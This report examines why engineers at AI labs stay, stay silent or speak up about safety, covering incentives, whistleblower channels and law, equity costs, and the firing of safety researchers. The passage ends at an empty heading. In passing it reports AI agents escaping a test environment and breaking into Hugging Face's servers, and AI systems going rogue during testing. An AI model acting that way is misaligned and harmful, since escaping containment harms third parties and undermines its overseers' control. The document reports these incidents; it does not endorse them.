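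Coxon's sacrifice is evidence that he meant what he said. But his OpenAI equity made leaving easier to afford, and he had spent three years on the work he now condemned. His departure doesn't show that those who stayed are insincere, since some of them think they can do more good where they are.

Consistency is a useful test of whether engineers believe the reasons they give. An engineer who says that someone else would build the model anyway, but condemns an arms dealer for making the same excuse, probably doesn't accept the replaceability argument as a general rule. An engineer who stays because her lab is careful should be able to name a commitment that, if broken, would make her leave. If the lab then breaks that commitment and she stays, either her original reason was a rationalisation or she has found another reason to stay.

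People's reasons can be mixed. In the Australian interviews, Orr and Davis found that practitioners worried about unintended effects even as they passed responsibility for those effects to users and machines. They would presumably have worried less if they had used these reasons purely as an excuse.

Reports from inside the labs also suggest that many staff are uneasy. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted Hieu Pham, then at OpenAI, who wrote "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." By September, dozens of people inside the companies had sounded "increasingly spooked", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Reporters mostly hear from people who want to talk, so these accounts can't show how common the feeling is.

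Distress can come from fear of obsolescence or from exhaustion, as well as from guilt or fear of catastrophe. *AI anxiety is so widespread* (Barry, 2026) reports panic attacks among veteran Microsoft researchers who felt they were making themselves obsolete. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long development pushes with more than 90 hours of work a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). Someone who works 90 hours a week and sleeps seven hours a night has about four hours a day left for everything else. Some engineers with doubts may keep building AI without having decided to, because they have hardly had time to think about it.

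## How much do company incentives override personal concern?

Engineers who stay at a company to make it more careful need time, staff and authority, and their employer controls all three. Deng and colleagues, whose review of 161 studies is the broadest account of responsible AI work in industry, found that practitioners have become much more aware of everyday harms such as bias. But more than 120 of the papers report that companies often give work on these harms lower priority than building and releasing products. Company incentives evidently get in the way of personal concern, but it is much harder to tell from this kind of evidence how often they override it.

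### How far to trust the review

Deng and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners published between 2018 and August 2025. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, then followed citations in both directions until they found no new studies. They read every paper without generative AI and sorted the findings into themes.

The review is thorough, but its findings are only as reliable as the studies it covers. Most of them used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and almost none used experiments. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. The review gives two conflicting figures for the share of papers with American participants, 80% and 38%, but most participants were clearly from Western countries.

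Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published papers that qualified for the review. Working for a company would be more likely to lead reviewers to soften criticism of the industry than to invent it. Their affiliation is therefore a reason to be cautious about the progress they report, but it gives little reason to doubt that companies neglect this work.

The figure of 120 represents about three quarters of the papers, not of companies or engineers. A paper can report low priority because a few participants complained of it. Researchers also tend to look for obstacles. For example, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) told their interviewees that they were interested in organisational barriers. People who work on responsible AI are also the most likely to notice when their company neglects it.

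The evidence of growing awareness has a similar weakness, because most of it compares different people at different times. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and a few believed their work raised no fairness problems. Participants in later studies could usually explain why fairness mattered, but they may have been more interested in it to begin with.

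Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023, so a change of sample can't explain differences between the two rounds. According to Deng and colleagues, these practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whether or not they had much experience of responsible AI work. However, they were describing a change in attitudes around them, which may not have affected what anyone built. ChatGPT also came out between the two rounds, so it isn't clear whether companies, colleagues or the news changed their minds.

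Awareness also differs from concern. Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that these issues exist and matter to the organisation, and treat it separately from how much someone values them compared with speed or accuracy. An engineer can know a lot about biased hiring models and still have little objection to building one. If awareness rises while companies' priorities stay the same, some engineers may be frustrated, but others may never have wanted to do anything differently.

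### Launch dates

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees met little open hostility and generally found engineers and product managers agreeable, but they ran into trouble when a recommendation threatened a launch date. One former employee of a large company recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

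Product managers decide how a team spends its time, but senior leaders set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. One interviewee said that no vice president would delay someone else's product over an ethical issue, because they would gain nothing from it. So a product manager who shares the ethics team's worries may still turn down its advice.

Teams often made this worse by asking for advice late, after training a model but before releasing it. Suppose a fairness problem takes one week to fix while a team is choosing its data, but six weeks once it has to collect new data, retrain the model and test it again. A manager who is willing to delay a launch by two weeks would agree to the early fix and refuse the late one, even though she cares equally about fairness in both cases. Interviewees reported better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage.

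Practitioners made similar complaints about their organisations in two studies published five years apart. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 and found that most organisations acted on harms only when journalists or regulators forced them to. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners about AI bias and found that organisations still put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection. Some said that they had set out to design a system responsibly, but that vague policies and fast development wore down their good intentions. Nine interviews can't establish how common this is, but they do suggest that greater awareness has not made the problem go away.

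### Promotion and performance targets

Many technology companies organise their work around a "North Star" metric, a number such as revenue or monthly users that every team tries to raise. Engineers' promotions depend on how much they contribute to it. Dave (a pseudonym), whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way".

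A doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement said that to overrule the engagement metric, his team had to show convincingly that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone do this.

A rough calculation shows why it is hard to argue for safety restrictions that reduce revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restricting some posts would cost a company $5 million in advertising, while leaving them up creates a probability *p* of a scandal that would cost it $100 million. Restricting the posts makes financial sense if *p* is more than 5%. The company can measure the lost advertising in a two-week test, but nobody can measure *p*, so the company tends to give more weight to the certain loss. If the public bears most of the harm and the scandal would cost the company only $10 million,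 *p* has to be above 50%, and even perfect evidence of a 30% risk would not justify the restriction financially.

Better measurement would help only with the first difficulty. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said a lack of suitable metrics was among their biggest challenges, though some thought misleading metrics were worse than none. Engineers who want to help may also ask for a target that no one can give them. When one ethics worker recommended software for checking whether a model works equally well for different groups, engineers asked him whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. There was often no legal standard that set one.

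Some ethics workers get around the metrics by avoiding the word "ethics". Kate, another pseudonymous interviewee, told product teams that she was there "to help you make a better product". This works when a harm is also a defect, as when speech recognition fails for people with certain accents. It works less well for a recommendation system that keeps people watching by making them angry, because that product is doing well by the company's own measure. Incentives therefore affect which concerns are considered, as well as how many.

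### Too few people and too little money

Many people who work on responsible AI do it alone or without pay. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked as individuals rather than in a team, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Some volunteers struggled to fit this work into their performance reviews. All the interviewees had some role in responsible AI, so these figures can't be generalized to all engineers.

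Later studies describe more jobs dedicated to responsible AI, but still large gaps in staffing. Companies assign engineers to the main model first, which leaves few people with the skills to test it for bias. Deng and colleagues also describe a vicious circle in which practitioners choose other work because they see that responsible AI teams lack resources. The people who remain have to cover more than their own jobs, which contributes to burnout. Some teams do only superficial tests because they lack time for deeper ones.

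Frequent reorganisations waste some of the effort that ethics workers put in. These workers seldom have authority to order changes, so they depend on personal relationships with engineers and managers, and a reorganisation can undo months spent building them. An intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three different bosses in three months.

Companies may also fail to act on recommendations after testing is finished. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not carried out. That figure includes auditors who had only one recommendation ignored, so it doesn't measure the share of recommendations that companies ignore.

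Start-ups generally have even less to spare. In a 2021 study that Deng and colleagues describe, people at small businesses and start-ups recognised the importance of checking their models for bias, but could do little of it because their companies were struggling to survive. A start-up with nine months of cash that stops for a month to run tests uses up 11% of the time it has left. A large company can have a separate team run the tests while other work continues. If people in both kinds of company care roughly equally, this difference is good evidence that resources matter. But people who choose start-ups may also be more willing to take risks, including with other people's interests.

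### The price of being the one who objects

When no formal process exists, raising a concern depends on someone being willing to annoy colleagues. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer, but left because he expected to discover a problem just before a launch and then "basically need to be the whistle-blower", without any protection. He thought it was unreasonable to leave such decisions to people who were often too junior to make them.

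When an engineer delays a launch over a safety concern, everyone can see the delay, but her manager can't easily tell whether she prevented harm or worried about nothing. A company that promotes people for results it can see will therefore discourage objections even if it never punishes anyone for them, though some employees do fear retaliation.

Several interviewees told Ali and colleagues that this burden falls most heavily on people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said that the people most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination. They may feel more obliged to speak up and also have more to lose.

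The interviews may understate these difficulties. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Some people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues described stress related to the work, and some left their organisations within about a year, although it isn't known whether stress was the reason.

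### When one person's concern became company practice

Individual concern has sometimes changed what companies do. Rakova and colleagues describe several cases in which volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. The volunteers went far beyond their jobs, sometimes at risk to their careers, and were not motivated by their employers' incentives. One interviewee built support by sending influential colleagues screenshots of a system's bad results.

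Work that used to depend on concerned individuals has become more routine. In early studies, developers found bias "by happenstance" or discussed it in "water cooler conversations". Since 2023, according to Deng and colleagues, many practitioners have described established procedures for testing fairness, and some developers test out of habit. Some companies have made model documentation part of employees' performance targets, so the system that discouraged this work can also reward it.

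A minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described compulsory assessments at the start of a project. If an assessment identified a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve the product. This takes some of the burden off individual engineers, who no longer have to decide whether a doubt is worth an argument with their manager.

Outside pressure often helped concerned employees make their case. In two recent studies that Deng and colleagues describe, work on explaining models' decisions won support inside companies once customers asked for it. Practitioners also point to the risk of breaking the law, and companies can hire people and write policies in response to a law that hasn't yet taken effect. Before such laws, the threat of bad publicity had a similar effect. Rakova and colleagues report that staff would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative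 news organisation, found out about a problem.

Regulation can make engineers aware of harms, as well as making companies listen to people who already care. Many European practitioners first learned about these issues through the European Union's privacy law, and many in the United States and Britain through company policies or public debate. Company incentives therefore don't always conflict with personal concern, because a rule that a company adopts to avoid a fine can teach its engineers to notice a harm.

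Many practitioners would welcome more rules. Malone-Gawu's interviewees often saw outside standards as a safeguard, because without them each company decides for itself what fairness means. The people Ali and colleagues spoke to agreed that financial penalties would get executives' attention, but some feared crude rules, such as a requirement that every platform collect data on its users' race or gender.

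In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already apply, companies often officially require fairness testing but rarely provide the experts to do it. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts committees and documents without changing its products. Added procedures are therefore weaker evidence of progress than a product that a company changed or withdrew.

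### Do the findings apply to frontier labs?

Most of the studies concern traditional machine learning, such as models that predict which patients will fall ill, rather than chatbots or other generative AI. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to the development of large general models, and they call for studies inside frontier labs.

Company incentives may override personal concern to different degrees at frontier labs and start-ups. Frontier labs have far more money, their leaders talk openly about catastrophic risks, and they test models for dangerous abilities before release. An engineer there who worries about catastrophe doesn't have to explain to her managers why the subject matters. But the labs also compete to release models quickly, and engineers can come to treat a formal test as one more task to finish before a launch.

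David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay in October 2026. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had spent three and a half years at the company. He helped draft its preparedness framework, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

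Robinson wrote that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He objected in particular to what it calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his argument that the inevitable failures become more serious as the technology becomes more capable. One of his examples was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

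*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the staffer's alternative was to copy nuclear power plants. These plants use slow planning and several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. This is a proposal about organisations, since it assumes that even conscientious people will make mistakes when they hurry.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests.

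The shelved launch counts against the idea that commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns at OpenAI. But Robinson could still be right, because a company can stop a model that fails a test and still leave too little time to design good tests. It's also unclear why OpenAI stopped the launch. After a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their test environments, releasing a model that had failed its safety tests could have been bad for business as well as dangerous.

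Robinson's account draws on 12 launches he saw from the inside, but he is one person, and people who leave in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. Other former OpenAI staff have made related complaints. Jan Leike had been at odds with the company's leadership before he left, according to Nolan. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over what researchers could publish about risk. All three men specialised in AI's risks or governance, so their accounts provide little evidence of how an ordinary engineer at OpenAI behaves before a deadline.

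### Do incentives decide everything?

If incentives decided everything, a concerned team and an unconcerned team would behave in the same way whenever they faced the same deadlines and targets. Testing this would require information about both concern and incentives. Suppose researchers measured how much team leaders cared about bias, and a company then gave some teams a fixed launch date and others a flexible one, at random. The researchers could count how many teams fixed a known bias problem before launch. The results might look like this:

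| Invented example | Fixed launch date | Flexible launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Unconcerned team leader | 10% fix the problem | 20% fix the problem |
| Concerned team leader | 15% fix the problem | 60% fix the problem |

In this example, concern raises the share of teams that fix the problem by 40 percentage points when the launch date is flexible, but by only 5 points when it is fixed, so a fixed date overrides most of the effect of concern. Concern still matters a great deal, because relaxing the deadline achieves little where the team leader doesn't care. If incentives decided everything, the two rows would be identical, because teams would fix the problem equally often whether or not their leader cared. No single figure would show how much of the behaviour is due to incentives, since the effect of incentives depends on concern and the effect of concern depends on incentives.

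Companies sometimes change their rules in one division before another, which comes close to an experiment. If a company began to count safety work towards promotion in half its divisions, researchers could compare how many problems each half found and fixed before and after the change. They would need outsiders to judge how serious the problems were, because employees who get credit for finding problems have a reason to report trivial ones.

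Interviews can't replace this comparison. An engineer who says she had no time to test for bias may be right, but nobody observes what she would have done with another week. "No time" is also a more respectable excuse than "I wasn't interested", so interviews probably exaggerate the effect of deadlines compared with indifference. They may also miss successes, because an engineer who fixes a problem in an afternoon has no reason to tell the ethics team, which hears mainly about cases that lead to an argument.

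Some apparent conflicts between incentives and conscience may instead reflect which people choose which jobs. In the Swiss experiments by Schneider and colleagues, the people who minded harmful work least were the most likely to apply for it. If careless companies attract careless engineers in the same way, those engineers would do little safety work even with generous deadlines.

Other people may never face a conflict between company incentives and personal concern. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Academics had repeatedly criticised one firm for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there told the researchers that ethical problems "rarely surface", so longer deadlines alone would probably not have changed his mind.

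The best evidence that incentives don't decide everything is how much teams differ. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed met curious, sympathetic colleagues on some teams and indifferent or defensive ones on others, and whether anyone dealt with a problem often depended on who those colleagues were. Dave used to find out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. Teams also differ in their deadlines and budgets, so personal concern may not explain all of this variation, but if it made no difference, Dave would have had little reason to care who he was presenting to.

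## Why do safety concerns go unreported?

An engineer whose team won't deal with a problem can tell a more senior manager, use a formal reporting channel, go to a regulator or a journalist, or leave. Some concerns are dropped at each stage, for different reasons. Most of the evidence comes from the later stages, because the news covers dismissals but not worries that people kept to themselves. It also comes mainly from safety staff rather than other engineers.

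### Noticing a problem and telling a manager

Engineers keep many of their safety concerns to themselves. An engineer who sees a model behave oddly in a test can usually think of several innocent explanations, such as a bug in the test. If she raises the alarm and is wrong, she has wasted her colleagues' time just before a launch, whereas if she keeps quiet about a real problem, probably nobody will find out that she noticed it.

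Engineers who are sure something is wrong may still feel unable to act. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had identified themselves. These ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Job insecurity and immigration status held some people back, and company incentives hindered others. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't get a concern resolved. Many participants did not work on AI.

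Immigration status matters because dismissal has worse consequences for engineers on work visas. An engineer on an American H-1B visa generally has 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country. A 5% chance of dismissal is therefore far more serious for her than for a colleague with citizenship and savings.

A problem can also go unreported because too many people have noticed it. Suppose that each of *n* engineers would gain *b* if anyone reported a flaw, and that whoever reports it pays a cost *c* in lost time or a manager's irritation. Each would rather leave it to a colleague, a situation that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If the engineers are alike and don't consult one another, each is willing to take a chance on silence until the probability that all the others stay silent reaches *c* ÷ *b*. The probability that nobody reports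 the flaw is then

(*c* ÷ *b*)^(*n* ÷ (*n* − 1)).

If the downside of reporting a flaw is a fifth as large as the benefit, two engineers leave it unreported 4% of the time, and ten leave it unreported 17% of the time. Real colleagues talk, and some would report a flaw whatever the others did, so the effect of group size is probably smaller in practice. It is still a good reason to make one named person responsible for reporting a given type of problem, rather than asking everyone to be vigilant.

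Other concerns reach senior people but go no further. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from 20 Democratic members of Congress. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) describes the letter, which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

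OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitoring software, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. A monitor is easier to build once the attack it must catch is known, so the replay doesn't prove that heeding the warning would have prevented the break-in. But the two employees had apparently found a real weakness. An engineer who hears that colleagues gave such a warning and nothing changed may decide that her own would be a waste of time, even if she isn't afraid of anyone.

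### Using an internal channel

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger at one's organisation, internally or to outsiders. A formal internal channel helps an employee whose manager is part of the problem. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The policy gave little detail about how the company would protect people who used it. Reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI in any resulting dispute, so an employee might hesitate to give it her evidence.

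Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy in late 2025. The Information has since reported that OpenAI updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps.

Employees can learn from a published policy where to send a report, but not what happened to the people who sent one. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, therefore wants companies to publish how often employees use their reporting channels and the results. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer looked into the subject. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

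The number of reports would mean little by itself, because a year without any could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to report. It would be more useful to know how many reports led to a change, and how many of the people who made them still worked at the company a year later.

Whistleblowers generally try internal channels first. About three quarters of recipients of whistleblower awards from the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had tried to raise the matter inside their organisation. All of them eventually reported to the SEC, so the figure doesn't measure how often internal channels succeed. But it suggests that companies get an early chance to deal with many of the problems that later embarrass them.

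Employees also judge a channel by what happens to people who object. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child exploitation. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination, which she denies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026). OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

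Most of her former colleagues have no way to tell which account is right. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this is enough to discourage those who remain from reporting concerns, because almost nobody could prove that such a firing was retaliation. An employer with good grounds for a dismissal may owe the dismissed person privacy, but if it doesn't explain the decision, the rest of the staff may assume it was retaliation.

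### How equity raises the cost of speaking

An engineer who loses her job at a frontier lab can probably find another well-paid one, but she may be unable to replace the unvested shares she forfeits. Suppose a lab gives a new engineer shares worth $1 million that vest evenly over four years, and the share price then rises fivefold. After two years her unvested shares are worth $2.5 million. If the lab fires her and a rival offers her a similar grant of $1 million over four years, she will receive $500,000 in shares over the next two years instead of $2.5 million, so the dismissal costs her $2 million. If *p* is the chance that speaking up gets her fired, *U* the value of her unvested shares and *R* the value of the shares that would replace them, the expected cost is

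*p* × (*U* − *R*).

If being dismissed would cost an engineer $2 million in equity, even after a new employer's grant, a 5% chance of dismissal is an expected loss of $100,000. If the share price had not moved since her original grant, the new grant would have fully replaced the old one and she would lose nothing. Speaking up is therefore most expensive at the companies that have grown fastest. An engineer may also delay a warning until her next vesting date.

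Employees normally keep their vested shares, whatever they say about the company. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticise the company, or lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, refused to make this lifelong promise. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and has since removed the policy.

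A non-disparagement agreement is much broader than a confidentiality agreement, which covers only a company's secrets. Someone who has promised not to disparage a company can't criticise it even using public information. An engineer who speaks up at work might lose her job and her unvested shares with it, but a departing OpenAI employee who wanted to remain free to criticise the company had to give up pay she had already earned.

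In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to let staff contact boards, regulators and independent experts anonymously. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other channels fail.

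The following month, insiders objected that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. Departing staff can now criticise the company without losing their vested shares, but current employees could still lose unvested shares.

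### Going to the authorities

Employees who take safety concerns outside the company risk losing influence as well as money. In early 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department, based on conversations with more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone's chief executive said that many of those who shared concerns expected to lose their say in later decisions if they went public (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). Someone who stays at a lab to make it safer therefore has a principled reason to keep quiet each time a problem arises.

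The law only partly protects engineers who report safety concerns. Most American whistleblower laws cover people who report that their employer has broken the law. An engineer who reports that a model is dangerous may not be covered, because building it may be legal.

| Law | What employees can report | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic danger from advanced AI, or breaches of the act | Covers staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks |
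| New York's labour law | Breaches of law, and dangers to public health or safety | Applies in one state |
| SEC rule on confidentiality agreements | Possible breaches of securities law | Concerns investors rather than public safety |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Potential breaches of EU law | Many risks may break no law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Breaches of law, and "substantial and specific" dangers to the public or national security | Still a bill in August 2026 |

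SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, was the first American state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. It protects safety warnings only if the danger involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Transformer notes that it also defines employees more narrowly than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. An engineer who works on speeding up training runs and happens to discover a serious problem may have no protection under it.

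The EU's AI Act adds protections for people who work with AI companies, and in late 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting concerns. But these will help an engineer in San Francisco less than an American law would.

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal because an employee would not have to show that anything illegal had happened. Their support is to be expected, since they campaign for whistleblowers and Koch founded AIWI. But they point out that federal law has protected government employees' reports of "substantial and specific" dangers for decades.

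The differences matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had warned a government agency in the spring of 2026 that the company monitored its tests poorly. A break-in at one company would be unlikely to meet California's threshold, and the engineer's job might not qualify her for protection. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing law would protect someone in this position. Under Grassley's bill, she would only need to reasonably believe there was a substantial and specific danger, but OpenAI could argue that a worry about monitoring was not specific enough.

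Legal protection also depends on enforcement. An SEC rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. But the SEC now puts less emphasis on cases under this rule, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. SEC awards to whistleblowers also fell steeply, to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. Even an engineer who wins a retaliation case may wait years for compensation, and the court cannot make other labs willing to hire her.

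The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did openly support SB 53.

### Three dismissals and the case for secrecy

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn of 2026, in a case that shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from a safety conversation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

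OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes a memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not publicly given details of the violations.

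Researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking information to the press and say they contacted outsiders only as part of their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and believed senior colleagues supported his work.

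Wang's case was about an executive's email. She says she had access to the account for recruiting, had asked IT to remove her access, and reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Someone leaking secrets might use that setting, but so might anyone who likes privacy. Because the messages are gone, nobody can use them to establish what the researchers shared or to clear them of leaking.

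OpenAI has good reasons to keep some things confidential. A description of a new model's design could save a rival months of work, and details of a security flaw could help an attacker. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the dismissals came after police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer's case isn't evidence for or against the three researchers, but it helps explain why the company was on edge. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI had also fired two researchers over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

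Secrecy can be a safety measure. Technical staff at several labs told Gladstone that their employers' security could not withstand a sustained theft attempt by a sophisticated attacker. If a model could do great harm in the wrong hands, a researcher who discusses its design over an insecure phone adds to the risk, so good intentions alone do not justify a leak.

Companies can keep secrets and still tell their staff clearly what the rules are. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be sensible even if OpenAI was right to fire them. Suppose the company forbids three of ten kinds of outside contact. Employees who know which three can carry on with the other seven. If they don't know, the cautious ones will avoid all ten, including conversations with auditors the company itself invited.

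The dismissals have plausibly frightened former colleagues, as the researchers say, but nobody has measured the effect. The members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November 2026.

### Leaving quietly, and counting those who stay silent

Resigning is the simplest way to stop contributing to a problem, and it requires no explanation. A departing engineer may keep her reasons to herself because another lab would rather not hire a critic. After leaving, she is still bound by her confidentiality agreement and can no longer check whether the problem still exists. If she leaves without saying why, the company loses someone who understood the danger and learns nothing from her departure.

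No good estimate exists of how many lab employees keep a serious concern to themselves. AIWI has designed a survey that could help. Coventry University's ethics board approved it, and AIWI was still inviting responses in June 2026. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers their awareness of concerns, the barriers to raising them and the channels they could use.

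The survey's weak point is how it confirms that respondents work at a lab. AIWI relies on where it recruits people, trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and checks for contradictory or suspicious responses, but a well-informed outsider might still pass. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata but says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and a nervous employee could well notice the inconsistency.

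After an accident, investigators could measure underreporting more directly. With access to the company's internal messages, they could list everyone who had seen warning signs, then count how many told a manager and how many filed a formal report. The company would have to promise not to punish those who said nothing, or engineers would be less willing to admit in the next investigation that they had noticed anything.

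## When have employee protests changed company decisions?

Engineers who are afraid to object alone can protest together, and joint protests have changed technology companies' decisions a few times, most clearly at Google in 2018. More often, companies have ignored the protesters or given them part of what they wanted. Google later withdrew its 2018 concessions. Most of the protests below are about government uses of AI, such as surveillance and targeting. Only *Pacing the Frontier* is mainly about losing control of advanced systems.

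| Protest | Demand | Participants | Company response | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | End a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage | 3,000 to 5,000 signatures, several resignations | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| Project Nimbus, Google, 2024 | End a cloud contract with the Israeli government | Dozens at sit-ins | Google fired about 50 people | The contract continued |
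| Israeli military work, Microsoft, 2025 | End all of it | No reliable total | Microsoft fired several protesters, then cut off some services to one military unit | Other Israeli work continued |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI, 2026 | Refuse two military uses of AI | Nearly 1,000 signatures | Both companies signed Pentagon deals, and OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its own | OpenAI's terms seem stricter than Google's |
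| *Pacing the Frontier*, several labs, 2026 | Government help to build tools for slowing AI | 1,134 signatures at launch, 1,324 five days later | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | It asked companies for nothing |

### What Google's staff won in 2018 and later lost

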